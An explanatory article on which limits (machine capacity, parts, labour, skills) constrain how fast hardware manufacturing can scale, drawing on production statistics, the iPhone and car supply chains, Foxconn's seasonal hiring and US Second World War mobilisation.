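# Does labour or automation limit how fast hardware manufacturing can scale?

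## What does it take to make more of a physical product?

Hardware manufacturing is the production of physical goods in quantity, such as cars, pumps, computer chips and robots. Scaling it means making more units per year, and how fast a producer can do that depends on which limit it reaches first. It may lack workers, a machine, a building or a part that a supplier has stopped shipping, or it may have to wait for a new plant to reach full speed. Automation, the use of machines for tasks that people did before, raises output only where those tasks were limiting it. Economists and production engineers use a small set of measures to tell these limits apart.

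### What a factory combines

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Detailed Industries* (2026), which covers 86 manufacturing industries, groups the inputs to production into hours worked, capital, energy, materials and purchased services. Capital means equipment, buildings, land and stocks of goods. Materials include raw materials such as steel and finished parts from other firms. Know-how is not counted as a separate input. The Bureau divides output by all the inputs combined to get total factor productivity, and treats its growth as the joint effect of everything it could not count directly, such as technology, skills, better management and the advantages of size.

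Producers can therefore make more by using more inputs or by getting more out of each input, and the figures for 2023 include an example of each. American motor vehicle output rose 18.7% while the industry's combined inputs rose 15.3%, so output per unit of input rose only about 3%. Makers of agricultural chemicals raised output by 20.8%, and most of that came from a 13.4% rise in productivity. Large increases usually come from more inputs. Between 1987 and 2023, total factor productivity changed by less than 2% a year, up or down, in all but four of the 86 industries. A producer who wants to double output within a year or two therefore mostly has to find more inputs.

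Some of those inputs are also made in factories. Economists call the machines, buildings and other equipment used to make things capital goods. They measure how much of them production requires with the capital-output ratio, which is the value of capital goods divided by the value of yearly output. A plant with $300 million of capital goods that makes $200 million of product a year has a ratio of 1.5. To double production with a second, identical plant, the owner needs another $300 million of capital goods, which somebody has to make first. If the owner can instead double production on the same machines by adding a second shift, the ratio falls to 0.75.

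### A line with four stations

Suppose a factory makes electric pumps, and every pump goes through casting, machining, assembly and then testing. These stations can handle 90, 40, 75 and 50 pumps an hour, respectively. The line makes only 40 an hour because every pump must be machined. Machining capacity is the binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage limits output. Adding more of any other input would not increase output.

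The manager now makes three improvements, one after the other.

| Step | Casting | Machining | Assembly | Testing | Pumps per hour | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 40 | 75 | 50 | 40 | Machining |
| Robots double assembly speed | 90 | 40 | 150 | 50 | 40 | Machining |
| Second set of machine tools | 90 | 80 | 150 | 50 | 50 | Testing |
| Second test bench | 90 | 80 | 150 | 100 | 80 | Machining |

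The assembly robots work, but at first they don't increase output because the machine tools limit the factory to 40 pumps an hour. They may still save wages. Doubling the machine tools raises output by only a quarter, to 50 an hour, because testing then becomes the limit. Adding a second test bench raises output to 80. Without the robots, assembly would have capped the line at 75, so they now add five pumps an hour. How much a piece of automation adds to output therefore depends on the capacity of the rest of the line when it is installed.

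Managers know this reasoning as the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt made popular in his novel *The Goal*. Goldratt wrote there that an hour saved away from the bottleneck is worthless. Stratechi's *Theory of Constraints*, which opens with that passage, gives an example from its author's time as a new chief operating officer. In the week before Black Friday, more than $500,000 of orders were waiting, and packed boxes were piling up in front of the two computers that printed the shipping labels. More packers would only have made the pile higher. Teaching material from ACCA, the accountancy body, adds that as a company removes one bottleneck after another, the last one is usually outside the factory, in the number of units that customers will buy.

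Demand also sets the pace a line must keep. The required interval between finished units is called takt time, which the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Takt Time* calculates as available production time divided by customer demand. German aircraft makers used the idea in the 1930s to decide how often to move each aircraft to the next station, and Toyota adopted it widely in the 1950s. If buyers want 480 pumps in an eight-hour day, the takt time is one minute. At the start, casting takes 40 seconds a pump and assembly takes 48, so both keep up. Machining takes 90 seconds and testing takes 72, so the manager should spend money on speeding up those two steps.

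New plants also have to search for the binding constraint, but under worse conditions. The production ramp is the period in which a new product or plant goes from its first units to its planned rate. Stations reach their design speed at different times: one machine may arrive late, another may produce too much scrap, and a supplier may still be ramping up its own production. The binding constraint can move several times before the line holds its takt time, and a plant that looks complete may be making a small fraction of its planned output.

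### Why a cheap part can stop the line

An input's share of a product's cost is a poor guide to how much it limits output. Wages might make up a quarter of the cost and a certain chip a thousandth, but a shortage of that chip can still stop production, as carmakers found in late 2025.

In September of that year, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. The plant ships simple chips used in brakes, electric windows and many other parts. The chips sell for fractions of a penny each, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, but the shortage led Nissan and Honda to cut production and the parts maker Bosch to shorten working hours at its factories. S&P Global (2025) estimated that Nexperia had only about 5% of revenue in the market for automotive discretes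 (chips with a single function, such as one transistor), though a much larger share of the number of chips.

Carmakers were held back by the lack of an approved substitute more than by price. A thousand such chips cost less than ten dollars, so a carmaker could have paid double or triple without much effect on the price of a car. But suppliers often solder these chips directly onto larger components, and any replacement has to pass tests that add months. One person in the industry told Reuters that the tests could take up to a year at the German supplier Hella. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had told its suppliers to hold several months' stock of chips, and Reuters counted it among the carmakers that avoided the worst of the shortage.

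The chips existed throughout, but an export ban constrained their supply. Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* notes that a constraint can be a policy as well as a physical thing. Two people told Reuters that even after some sales resumed within China, finished chips piled up in Dongguan because the plant could not process all the payments in yuan. A spokesperson for Nexperia's owner denied any backlog.

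An input can also be a large cost without limiting output. In September 2026 Ford cancelled every production crew at its Dearborn truck plant for nearly a week. Reuters' *Ford F-150 truck production down for nearly a week at Michigan plant* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed a supply problem. The crews were available, so extra workers or robots would not have built more trucks that week. BMW also lost shifts to a supply problem in November 2026, reportedly at Regensburg, Leipzig and Oxford. *Fehlende Teile*, a report by the German news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, put one lost shift at a few hundred cars.

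An input limits production to the extent that having slightly more of it, with everything else unchanged, would increase output. Economists call the value of that extra output the input's shadow price. The shadow price of a missing chip can approach the profit on a whole car, regardless of what the chip costs, while that of an additional worker at a plant without parts is zero.

All of this concerns single products over weeks or months. Over longer periods, producers change the mix of inputs they use. Labour productivity rose in 78 of the 86 American manufacturing industries between 1987 and 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the most common main source of growth was industries replacing their own labour with bought-in materials and services. A firm can redesign a product to avoid a scarce part or hand work to a supplier, so an input whose shortage stops production this month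 may matter little in ten years.

### Idle capacity

Factories can often make up lost shifts later, dpa noted in the BMW case. They can do this because they seldom run at full capacity. Utilisation is the share of installed equipment's hours or capacity that is used, and it is measured in two ways that produce very different figures.

The first measure, capacity utilization, is output as a share of capacity. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* defines capacity as the most a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to run the equipment. American factories averaged 78.2% of capacity between 1972 and 2024 and went above 90% only in wartime. In June 2026 they ran at 75.7%, according to the Federal Reserve's July 2026 release, with electrical equipment at 85.8%, machinery at 81.5%, and motor vehicles and parts at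 69.6%. For industry as a whole, including mines and utilities, the latest figure is 76.4% for October, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026).

A rise in capacity utilisation from 75.7% to 90% would mean about 19% more output from existing factories. That gain is not guaranteed, because the definition of capacity assumes that inputs are available, so a truck plant with no parts still counts.

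The other version counts the hours a plant runs. A week has 168 hours, and a plant that works one eight-hour shift on five days uses 40, or 24%. This leaves far more room to increase output, though some of it is unusable because tools wear out and machines need maintenance. The choice of version affects any estimate of how fast industry could grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts that calculates growth rates for a fully automated economy, sets out four levels of utilisation, from present practice to round-the-clock running, because the same machines produce more at each higher level, which lowers the capital-output ratio.

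### Learning and doubling

Producers also get better at making a thing by making it. The learning curve is the fall in unit cost or labour hours with each doubling of cumulative production, and the usual formula is

cost = a × Q^(-b)

where a is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far and b sets how steep the fall is. For a drop of 20% per doubling, 2^(-b) has to equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first robot off a line costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth $51,200. After ten doublings, at unit 1,024, the cost is about $10,700. The next ten doublings bring it to roughly $1,150, but they take more than a million further robots.

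The formula describes a pattern in past data, and a particular product need not follow it, especially not all the way down to the price of its raw materials. If labour hours per unit fall by 20%, the same crew can make 25% more units, so learning can ease a labour shortage but not a shortage of parts such as chips.

How quickly the doublings come depends on growth. A plant with flat output doubles its cumulative total after the second year, the fourth and the eighth, and learning slows to a crawl. With steadily growing output the doublings keep coming at equal intervals. For anything that grows at a steady rate g,

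doubling time = 0.693 / g

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and g is the continuously compounded rate per year. At 3% a year (g = 0.03) a quantity doubles in about 23 years. At g = 0.8, a rate that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses for a fully automated economy, it doubles in a little over ten months.

### One product or the whole economy

A company that wants to make ten times as many pumps can hire machinists from other firms, buy machine tools that would have gone to someone else, and outbid other buyers for steel. Its growth partly displaces what those people and machines were doing before. While the industry is small, few people notice. An industry that employs one worker in a thousand can double its workforce nearly ten times before it has hired everybody. If labour hours per unit fell 20% with each doubling of output, it could double its output about fifteen times. Long before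 that, wages would have risen and other industries would have begun competing to keep their staff.

The world as a whole cannot expand production by bidding workers and machines away from other producers. Apart from the unemployed and people who could be drawn into paid work, the available workers are already employed, and additional machines have to come from the world's own factories. A single country has more room to expand because it can import machines and admit workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that rich economies do not build factories as fast as they can because nobody could staff them, since new workers cannot be manufactured. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects robots that build robots to remove the labour limit, but also expects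 the early boom to resemble the expansion of a single product, with investors bidding machinery and construction workers away from everyone else and the prices of physical goods rising.

A single firm and a whole country can face different binding constraints at the same time. One firm may be able to hire all the machinists it needs by paying above the going wage, but if every firm in the country tries this, the supply of machinists may limit how much they can produce. A carmaker can also lose a week's output to a chip shortage that hardly shows in the national figures.

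## How much of manufacturing is labour, and when do workers run short?

The labour of assembling an iPhone is about 5% of what it costs to make, while labour is about 47% of the value that American manufacturing adds. The larger figure is closer to labour's share of costs along a whole supply chain, and it matters more when an entire economy tries to make more goods.

### Labour's share of the cost

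Value added is a factory's sales minus what it pays other firms for parts, materials and services. American manufacturers paid $1.359 trillion in wages and benefits in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* series. Their value added ran at about $2.89 trillion a year in the second half of 2024, according to the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, so labour's share was 47%. The rest went mostly to profits, interest and the replacement of worn-out machines and buildings.

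Labour's share is much lower when measured against total output, which includes the steel, chips and services that manufacturers bought. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows technology policy, reports manufacturing output of $6.2 trillion for 2022. Pay that year was $1.254 trillion, or about 20% of output.

The share drops again for a plant near the end of the chain, such as a car factory, which buys most of its parts. In 2021, American plants making cars and light trucks paid $23.1 billion for labour, and vehicle output was $315 billion, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Compensation for Manufacturing* and *Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* series. Labour was therefore about 7% of the value of output, or slightly more, since the output figure also includes heavy trucks. In 1987, labour's share of cost in vehicle assembly was 10.4%.

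The same statistics give a rough figure for hours per car. People in American vehicle assembly worked 638 million hours in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* series, and the industry's output was worth $411 billion. That is about $645 of output per hour, so a car worth $40,000 when it leaves the plant takes about 62 hours. This includes managers and maintenance staff as well as line workers, but not workers at the companies that made the engine parts, seats or electronics.

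Labour cost per vehicle varies widely between carmakers from different countries. *Why Automakers Need To Focus On Labor Cost Per Vehicle* (Schmidt, Hirsch and Wong, for the consultancy Oliver Wyman) compared more than 250 assembly plants. The average in 2024 was $585 for Chinese carmakers, $769 for Japanese, $1,341 for American and $3,307 for German ones. The American figure is about half of what official statistics imply, presumably because the consultants count fewer kinds of worker. The study also found that labour makes up 65% to 70% of conversion cost, which is the cost of turning parts into a car, excluding the parts themselves. A carmaker can therefore treat labour as the largest cost it controls, even though labour is a small part of the car's price.

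Labour cost per vehicle also depends on production volume. Among companies that make only electric cars, it ranged from $1,502 to $13,291, and Schmidt and colleagues link the high costs to low production. A line needs most of its crew whether it makes ten cars a day or a hundred, so output can grow much faster than the workforce during a production ramp.

### The labour inside a phone

*Capturing Value in Global Networks* (Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick, 2011) works out who received the money from an iPhone 4. It combines a teardown, in which analysts take a product apart and price each component, with its own estimates of wages and profits. Apple received $549 for each phone and kept $321 as gross profit. The table below divides up the remaining factory cost of about $229, and its last column adds a rough estimate of the pay in each part.

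| Part of the factory cost | Amount | Pay contained in it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in China, for assembly and some components | $10 | $10 |
| Other wages for making components | $19 | $19 |
| Materials and other non-labour inputs | $120 | about $56 |
| Suppliers' gross profits | $80 | some, not estimated |

The $56 comes from tracing the price of materials back through the supply chain. A supplier's price covers its wages, its profit and its purchases from other suppliers. Those suppliers' prices divide in the same way, so tracing every purchase back to the start leaves only wages, profits and some taxes. If wages make up 47% of that total, as they do in American manufacturing, $120 of materials includes about $56 of pay for miners, chemical workers, truck drivers and others. The real share could be higher or lower, since many of these inputs come from other countries and industries.

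With that estimate, pay makes up at least $85 of the phone's factory cost, or 37%. Wages paid in China, including those for final assembly, make up at most $10, or about 4%. The true total for pay is higher than $85, because suppliers also use their gross profit to pay engineers and office staff and to buy machines, which took labour to build.

Newer phones look similar. Wayne Lam of the teardown firm TechInsights estimated that the parts of an iPhone 16 Pro cost about $550, and that assembly and testing brought the total to around $580 (Stern, Tong and Nguyen, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). He put assembly labour in China at about $30, which is 5% of the factory cost and under 3% of the $1,100 price. At the 28 yuan an hour (about $4.20) that one plant in China offered temporary workers in 2026, $30 buys about seven hours of work.

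A robot that did all of the final assembly for free would therefore cut the cost of the phone by about 5%, and most of the people who contribute to it would still work elsewhere in the supply chain. A phone company can also afford to pay assemblers much more, since doubling their pay would add $30 to a $1,100 phone. If a shortage of assemblers ever limits production, the cause is more likely to be the time it takes to find them than the wages they ask for.

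### Two hundred thousand people by September

Apple usually launches its new phones in September, so the factories that assemble them need far more people in late summer than in spring. The largest is in Zhengzhou in central China and belongs to Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. China Labor Watch, a labour rights group, sent investigators to work there in 2025 and interviewed 102 workers. Its report *Apple’s Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025) estimates that the plant had 150,000 to 200,000 workers at the peak, and that more than half were temporary agency staff, although the legal limit is 10%.

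The rise in the joining bonus shows how urgently the plant needed workers. Agencies offered no bonus in June, 4,800 yuan in early July and 9,800 yuan ($1,380) in August, more than four months' base pay. Workers forfeited it if they left within 90 days. In September the plant dropped its compulsory medical examination to hire faster. Most employees worked 60 hours a week, and some worked 75. Students paid 12 yuan an hour covered night shifts, and some schools required the placement for graduation. The plant may have used students to save money, but the rise in the bonus is hard to explain without a shortage.

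Foxconn hires extra workers every year to meet launch demand. It took on 50,000 in August 2024 and lets such workers go once it has met the demand, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone assembly is shifting to India*. In August 2026 it was hiring again in Zhengzhou, Shenzhen, Nanning and other cities. Global Times' *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (2026) cites a recruiter in Zhengzhou who said the bonus had risen from 6,000 yuan in July to 7,800, and temporary pay from 26 to 28 yuan an hour.

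The Zhengzhou site also has many machines. 人民网's *AI赋能中国智造 郑州智能终端产线一线观察* (2026), a report on the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, describes robot arms, automated carts and AI inspection that finds microscopic flaws within seconds. The reporter visited in October 2026, less than two months after the recruitment drive, so automation there has so far not replaced mass hiring.

Few other places could supply so many people so quickly. Fortune (2025) reports 105 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States. A workforce of 200,000 would be about 0.2% of the Chinese total and 1.5% of the American one. Apple's suppliers would need many of those people for only a few months a year.

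Apple has put more weight on skills. Asian Century Institute's *Designed in California but made all over the world* describes the argument by Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive until 2026, that China stopped being a cheap place to hire many years ago. In his best-known example, from 2017, Cook said that tooling engineers in the United States might not fill a room, while those in China would fill several football fields. Tooling engineers design the moulds, dies and fixtures that shape and hold parts during production.

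### Shortages of price and place

Economists tend to be suspicious of the word "shortage", because an employer who cannot find workers at 26 yuan an hour may find plenty at 35. An apparent lack of people may be an unwillingness to pay more. Much of the evidence from Zhengzhou fits this reading. The plant grew to nearly 200,000 people within just over a month of raising its bonus. According to China Labor Watch, its recruiters also rejected applicants over 48, systematically excluded Uyghurs, and turned down Tibetans and members of some other minorities. The plant could have hired from these groups if it had run out of other applicants.

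The cost of the bonus was also modest. Over 90 days at 60 hours a week, 9,800 yuan comes to about $1.80 an hour. At seven hours of labour a phone, that adds about $13, or 2% of the factory cost. Foxconn would struggle to pay this alone, since China Labor Watch puts its profit margins at around 3%. But Apple earns about $400 on each iPhone 16 Pro, according to TechInsights' *How U.S. and China Tariffs Are Reshaping the iPhone and Smartphone Industry* (2025).

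There is also no clear sign that the shortage is getting worse. The bonus of 7,800 yuan in August 2026 was below the peak a year earlier. This is weak evidence, though, because Apple was expected to launch only its three most expensive models that autumn and delay the standard iPhone until 2027, so Foxconn may have needed fewer workers.

Companies can also move to where the workers are. Schmidt and colleagues note that French carmakers have shifted much of their production to Morocco, where labour costs less per vehicle than in China. For American carmakers, building in Mexico saves at least $1,000 per vehicle, according to Oliver Wyman's *Automakers Make Tweaks Not Strategic Reversals With Tariffs*. Apple has been moving some phone assembly to India. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, estimated in May 2025 that assembling an iPhone costs $30 there and $390 in the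 United States, according to New Kerala's *Made in India iPhones will still be cheaper in US*.

The $30 estimate for assembling a phone in India is oddly high given wages there. Outlook Business' *Why 'Made in America' iPhones Are Still a Distant Dream for Apple* puts average yearly pay for a production worker at about $2,000 in India, $13,000 in China and $32,000 in the United States. If Indian assemblers earn less than a sixth of Chinese pay and assembly still costs $30 a phone, then either Indian plants use far more hours per phone or someone has reused the Chinese estimate for India. Low wages don't guarantee cheap assembly when the workforce and local suppliers are new.

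President Trump has objected to Apple's move to India and wants iPhones for American buyers to be made in America, which would be harder. Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because nobody assembles phones there on a comparable scale. Lam estimates that American assembly labour would cost $300 a phone, raising the $580 factory cost by 47%. Bank of America analysts expected higher labour costs to add only 25% and put the total increase at up to 90%, according to MacRumors' *Bank of America* (2025).

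Apple could pay Lam's extra $270 out of its margin and still earn about $130 on each phone, so the move would be a bad deal but not impossible. Time is a more serious obstacle. Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, told Stern and colleagues that the move would take years, and TechInsights lists infrastructure, skilled labour and the automation of assembly as the main difficulties. The argument about price and place is therefore strong over five or ten years. It is weaker for a company that wants to double production by next autumn, because training toolmakers and building a network of suppliers take much longer than raising wages.

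### Assemblers, technicians and engineers

How long a shortage lasts, and whether automation relieves it, depends on which workers are missing.

Assemblers are the quickest to replace. New recruits in Zhengzhou received one day of training, though their supervisors had them sign for three, and then placed components, tightened screws or scanned parts. A machine that could do these tasks would reduce the number of recruits a factory needs, but seasonal demand makes one harder to justify. If a robot works only during the four-month peak, its purchase price per phone is three times what it would be if it worked all year. Foxconn can let temporary workers go in November, but it has to keep paying for a robot. Many assembly tasks are also difficult for machines to do.

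Over a longer period, ageing may change the calculation. China's working-age population is shrinking, and a factory that refuses applicants over 48 will have trouble hiring sooner than one that accepts them. It could raise its age limit before buying robots, at least for jobs that don't require sharp eyesight or long night shifts.

Skilled workers such as machinists, electricians and maintenance technicians take much longer to train than assemblers, and employers pay them more. In Zhengzhou, technical workers on Foxconn's own payroll earned about 3,500 to 5,100 yuan a month with overtime in 2025, compared with 3,000 to 3,500 for ordinary workers. In August 2026, Foxconn offered equipment maintenance engineers at its Nanning plant up to 12,000 yuan a month, according to Global Times. Automating assembly tends to worsen the shortage of skilled workers, at least at first, because every robot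 needs someone to install, program and repair it. A company that replaces a thousand assemblers with machines may then be short of fifty technicians, who are harder to find.

The need for engineers depends more on the number of new products and production lines than on the number of units made. A mould for a phone case takes about the same design work whether the factory makes ten thousand cases or ten million. Engineers are therefore scarcest before production starts, when a company is opening a plant or moving one to another country. Software that designs tools and plans production could ease this shortage even if people still did all the assembly, but robot arms on the line would not.

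### When every factory is hiring

Foxconn could recruit from other jobs, schools and a migrant workforce of about 300 million people. If all of a country's manufacturers expanded at once, they would have to take many of their new workers from shops, hospitals and building sites.

The number of extra workers needed to raise output depends on productivity. If output per hour stays the same, 10% more output takes 10% more hours, which for American manufacturing means about 1.3 million more people. Output per hour there has been roughly flat (ITIF, *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated*, 2026). ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, wants Congress to give firms a 25% tax credit for buying robots, AI systems and manufacturing software.

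More equipment does not always produce more goods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) shows that capital input in American manufacturing grew by 1.7% a year between 2019 and 2024 and labour input by 0.2%, while output fell by 0.8% a year. These figures don't prove that factories lacked workers. Purchases of materials, energy and services also fell, by 2.7% a year, which suggests weak demand or expensive supplies more than a labour shortage.

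A standard formula in economics gives an idea of how much extra factories would achieve if the workforce stayed the same:

output = A × K^0.53 × L^0.47

Here K is capital, L is labour and A is technology. The exponents are capital's and labour's shares of value added, which is right if machines and workers are paid roughly what they contribute and the shares stay constant as the mix changes. Doubling capital with the same workforce multiplies output by 2^0.53, or about 1.44. To double output with capital alone, the country would need 3.7 times as many machines and buildings. Each further doubling would multiply the capital needed by 3.7 again, so the capital-output ratio would keep rising and each increase in output would take more investment than the last. If machines could do all the work, the exponent on labour would drop to zero, and doubling capital would double output.

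Even the factor of 1.44 assumes that firms have time to redesign their plants so that each worker can run more equipment. Binder's argument that rich countries could not staff many more factories applies most directly to plants built to current designs, which need as many workers as today's plants. If a country doubled the number of these plants but had no more workers, it could run each one for only half as many hours, and total output would stay the same.

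## What limited production in past surges?

During the Second World War, the United States ran short of machines, metal and parts before it ran short of workers. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the war economy, reports that 5 million Americans were unemployed at the end of 1941. The country opened many factories at once and found people to run them. Its munitions output, which includes ships, aircraft and army vehicles as well as ammunition, rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

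### From machine tools to workers

The War Production Board, the federal agency that directed American industry from January 1942, described the order of the shortages in its own account, *War Production in 1944* (1945). The years in the table are approximate because each shortage overlapped with the next.

| Year | Munitions output (1943 prices) | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | $8.5 billion | Factory buildings and machine tools |
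| 1942 | $31.6 billion | Steel, copper and aluminium |
| 1943 | $56.4 billion | Parts such as bearings, valves and electric motors |
| 1944 | $61.3 billion | Workers with particular skills, in particular towns |

Every arms plant needed machine tools to cut and shape metal, and so did any firm that wanted to make more machine tools. Time's *Bottlenecks*, an article from the early build-up, describes the trade as slow craft work by small family firms with little capital to expand. A specialised tool could take two years to make. Many of the tools already in American factories were old. In one count of about 121,000, firms had bought two-thirds before 1928.

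Once the new plants had their tools, they could use more metal than the mills and smelters supplied. In 1942 the Maritime Commission, which ran the merchant shipbuilding programme, cancelled a large shipyard that Andrew Higgins was building. The Commission convinced Congress that steel was short, though Higgins blamed rival shipbuilders who feared postwar competition, according to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history site. When metal began to arrive in quantity, factories ran out of bearings, valves, small motors, diesel engines and crankshafts. The War Production Board described the history of war production as a history of breaking bottlenecks.

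By 1944 the Board considered labour the only really tight resource, though it saw many separate shortages in particular trades, plants and places rather than a general lack of workers. Makers of tyres and heavy cotton cloth were among the worst affected. The government responded with incentive pay, a seven-day week in tyre plants, and leave for some skilled soldiers to return to factory work. The government had caused part of the problem by cutting some orders earlier in the year. Workers left, and plants could not rebuild their crews quickly when the orders came back.

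The sequence was less tidy than it appears in the table. The Board admitted that the country had too little of almost everything in 1942, and some ammunition programmes were again waiting for machine tools in 1944. But academic work supports the general order. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that metals were no longer scarce by mid-1943. They also cite the historian Frederic Lane, who concluded that in 1944 engines and skilled labour limited shipbuilding more than steel did.

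Landon-Lane and Rockoff attribute the fall in metal output after 1943 to lower orders, but copper may be an exception. The CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* says copper mines could not keep up their record output of 1942 and 1943 because they had lost skilled workers and lacked machinery and developed ore. When a factory runs short of copper, the underlying cause can therefore be a shortage of miners.

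It is also unclear how much the labour shortage of 1944 held back total munitions output. Output was already levelling off in late 1943, and the military cut its planned deliveries for 1944 from $68.6 billion at the start of the year to $62.1 billion by December. The Board attributed some of the cuts to lower needs and others to the impossibility of expanding production fast enough. Demand may have been the last binding constraint on munitions output as a whole.

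### Rationing metal

The government first dealt with shortages by giving each contract a priority rating and requiring manufacturers to complete higher-rated contracts first. But no official wanted to be blamed for a delay, so officials gave too many contracts the top rating, A-1. The government split A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ratings. The ratings determined which orders a mill filled first, but they didn't limit total orders to the metal available.

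The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, instead rationed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. The military services and other large buyers, called claimant agencies, told the Board how much of each metal they needed, and the Board compared the total with expected supply. For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, and the Board expected about 15.4 million. It allotted them about 85% of their request, which was still more than the expected supply, possibly to keep the mills under pressure.

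Each agency divided its share among its main contractors and gave them allotment numbers, which worked like ration tickets. Contractors passed some of these to their subcontractors. The numbers went with each order to a mill, which had to honour them. Anyone who cheated could be fined $10,000, imprisoned for a year or both.

The Board expected rationing three metals to bring the rest of the economy into balance. An agency that got only 85% of the steel it wanted would have to plan fewer tanks, so it would also need fewer engines, tyres and workers. This works if metal is the binding constraint, but if something else is, the agencies will be allotted more metal than they can use.

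That seems to be what happened. In the third quarter of 1943, when the plan became compulsory, agencies passed on only 93.2% of their carbon steel allotments to contractors. Some may have kept a reserve, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the lost and unused tickets show that tickets were not worth much, which would mean the shadow price of metal had fallen close to zero.

Many historians have nevertheless credited the plan with the success of American war production, partly because annual output rose by nearly 80% between 1942 and 1943. Monthly figures make this hard to believe, because munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested when the trend in total output changed. They found that growth sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no acceleration when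 the plan took effect. In a separate regression, the plan's estimated effect on most types of munitions was positive but small, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Munitions seem to have arrived late mainly because factories take time to build. Metal was short in 1942, and new mills and smelters did more to end the shortage than the rationing of 1943. Once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, the aluminium company Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

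### Spare workers and converted factories

The wartime economy started with millions of unemployed people and could convert factories that were making other things, two advantages that a future surge might lack. The Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production* describes how companies that had made cars, appliances and toys switched to war production.

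Landon-Lane and Rockoff found evidence that labour supply and plant conversion both mattered. Munitions output grew faster in months that followed high unemployment. This suggests that available labour helped, but unemployment was falling as new plants opened, so the two effects are hard to separate. Their evidence on conversion is more specific. Output of most kinds of munitions accelerated suddenly in January 1942, but output of combat and motor vehicles did not. The Army could buy trucks from existing civilian lines, so it didn't have to wait for new plants.

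High wages also drew people across the country. When DuPont began building a powder plant near Charlestown, Indiana, the town grew from 800 people to 15,000, and many of the newcomers could find neither work nor housing.

The surge in munitions is evidence of how fast one group of products can grow, but the economy as a whole grew much more slowly. American output of industrial materials rose by only about 35% between 1939 and 1942. By 1944, munitions made up about 31% of the value of the country's output, so much of the increase in munitions came from labour and machines that had been making other things. Hiring the unemployed also raised total output, but that source of growth runs out once they have jobs.

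### Bombers and Liberty ships

The best-known war plants were slow to start. Ford began building its Willow Run plant in Michigan in spring 1941 to make B-24 bombers on a moving line, the way it made cars. The first bomber that Ford assembled there came off the line in autumn 1942, and the plant didn't reach its target of about one an hour until 1944. Over the war it made more than 8,600, including kits for other plants to assemble. It had trouble keeping workers, partly because there was little housing nearby.

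The rest of the aircraft industry also peaked late. In May 1940, a plan to make 50,000 planes had seemed far-fetched, according to the War Production Board. In 1944 the industry made 96,359, and B-24 production was more than double the 1943 level. Output per hour rose quickly in 1943 and 1944. Aircraft makers had hired early for the orders they expected, and their experienced workers had spent much of 1942 training recruits. New plants that each made a single model opened in 1943.

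Shipyards kept more detailed records. In about four years, 16 American yards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships, which were standard cargo vessels. The table uses figures from *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) to show how quickly the four largest yards improved.

| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship | Fewest hours for any ship | Days to build, first and last |
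|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 406,000 | 273 and 48 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 302,000 | 159 and 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 412,000 | 244 and 40 |
| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 294,000 | 253 and 25 |

A shipyard's output depends mainly on how many building berths it has and how long each hull occupies one. A yard with 16 berths can launch about 29 ships a year if each hull occupies a berth for 200 days, and almost 195 if that falls to 30 days. The Liberty yards shortened this time by welding large sections elsewhere in the yard and lifting them onto the hull with cranes. This also saved labour, because welders could place the plates at a convenient angle or use automatic equipment. In 1943 the yards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships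 Part 3*.

### How much of the gain was learning?

Calship built 336 Liberty ships, so its cumulative output doubled a little over eight times. The last ship took 73% fewer labour hours than the first, a fall of about 14% per doubling. Allan Searle's 1945 study found falls of 12% to 24% per doubling across the yards. Leonard Rapping's 1965 study concluded that experience was raising productivity, and economists came to treat the Liberty ships as some of the best evidence for learning by doing.

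Rapping had no good data on equipment, so he measured each yard's capital by its number of berths, which hardly changed during the war. Thompson found in government records that the yards had kept adding cranes, welding equipment and workshops. At Calship, the two approvals that paid for the berths and their supporting facilities made up only a third of all investment. In January 1942, after the yard had started 19 ships, the Maritime Commission approved $2.8 million for more workshops and welding equipment. In June it approved another $1.9 million, mostly for larger cranes. Equipment and cumulative output rose together, so leaving out the equipment would make its effect look like the effect of experience.

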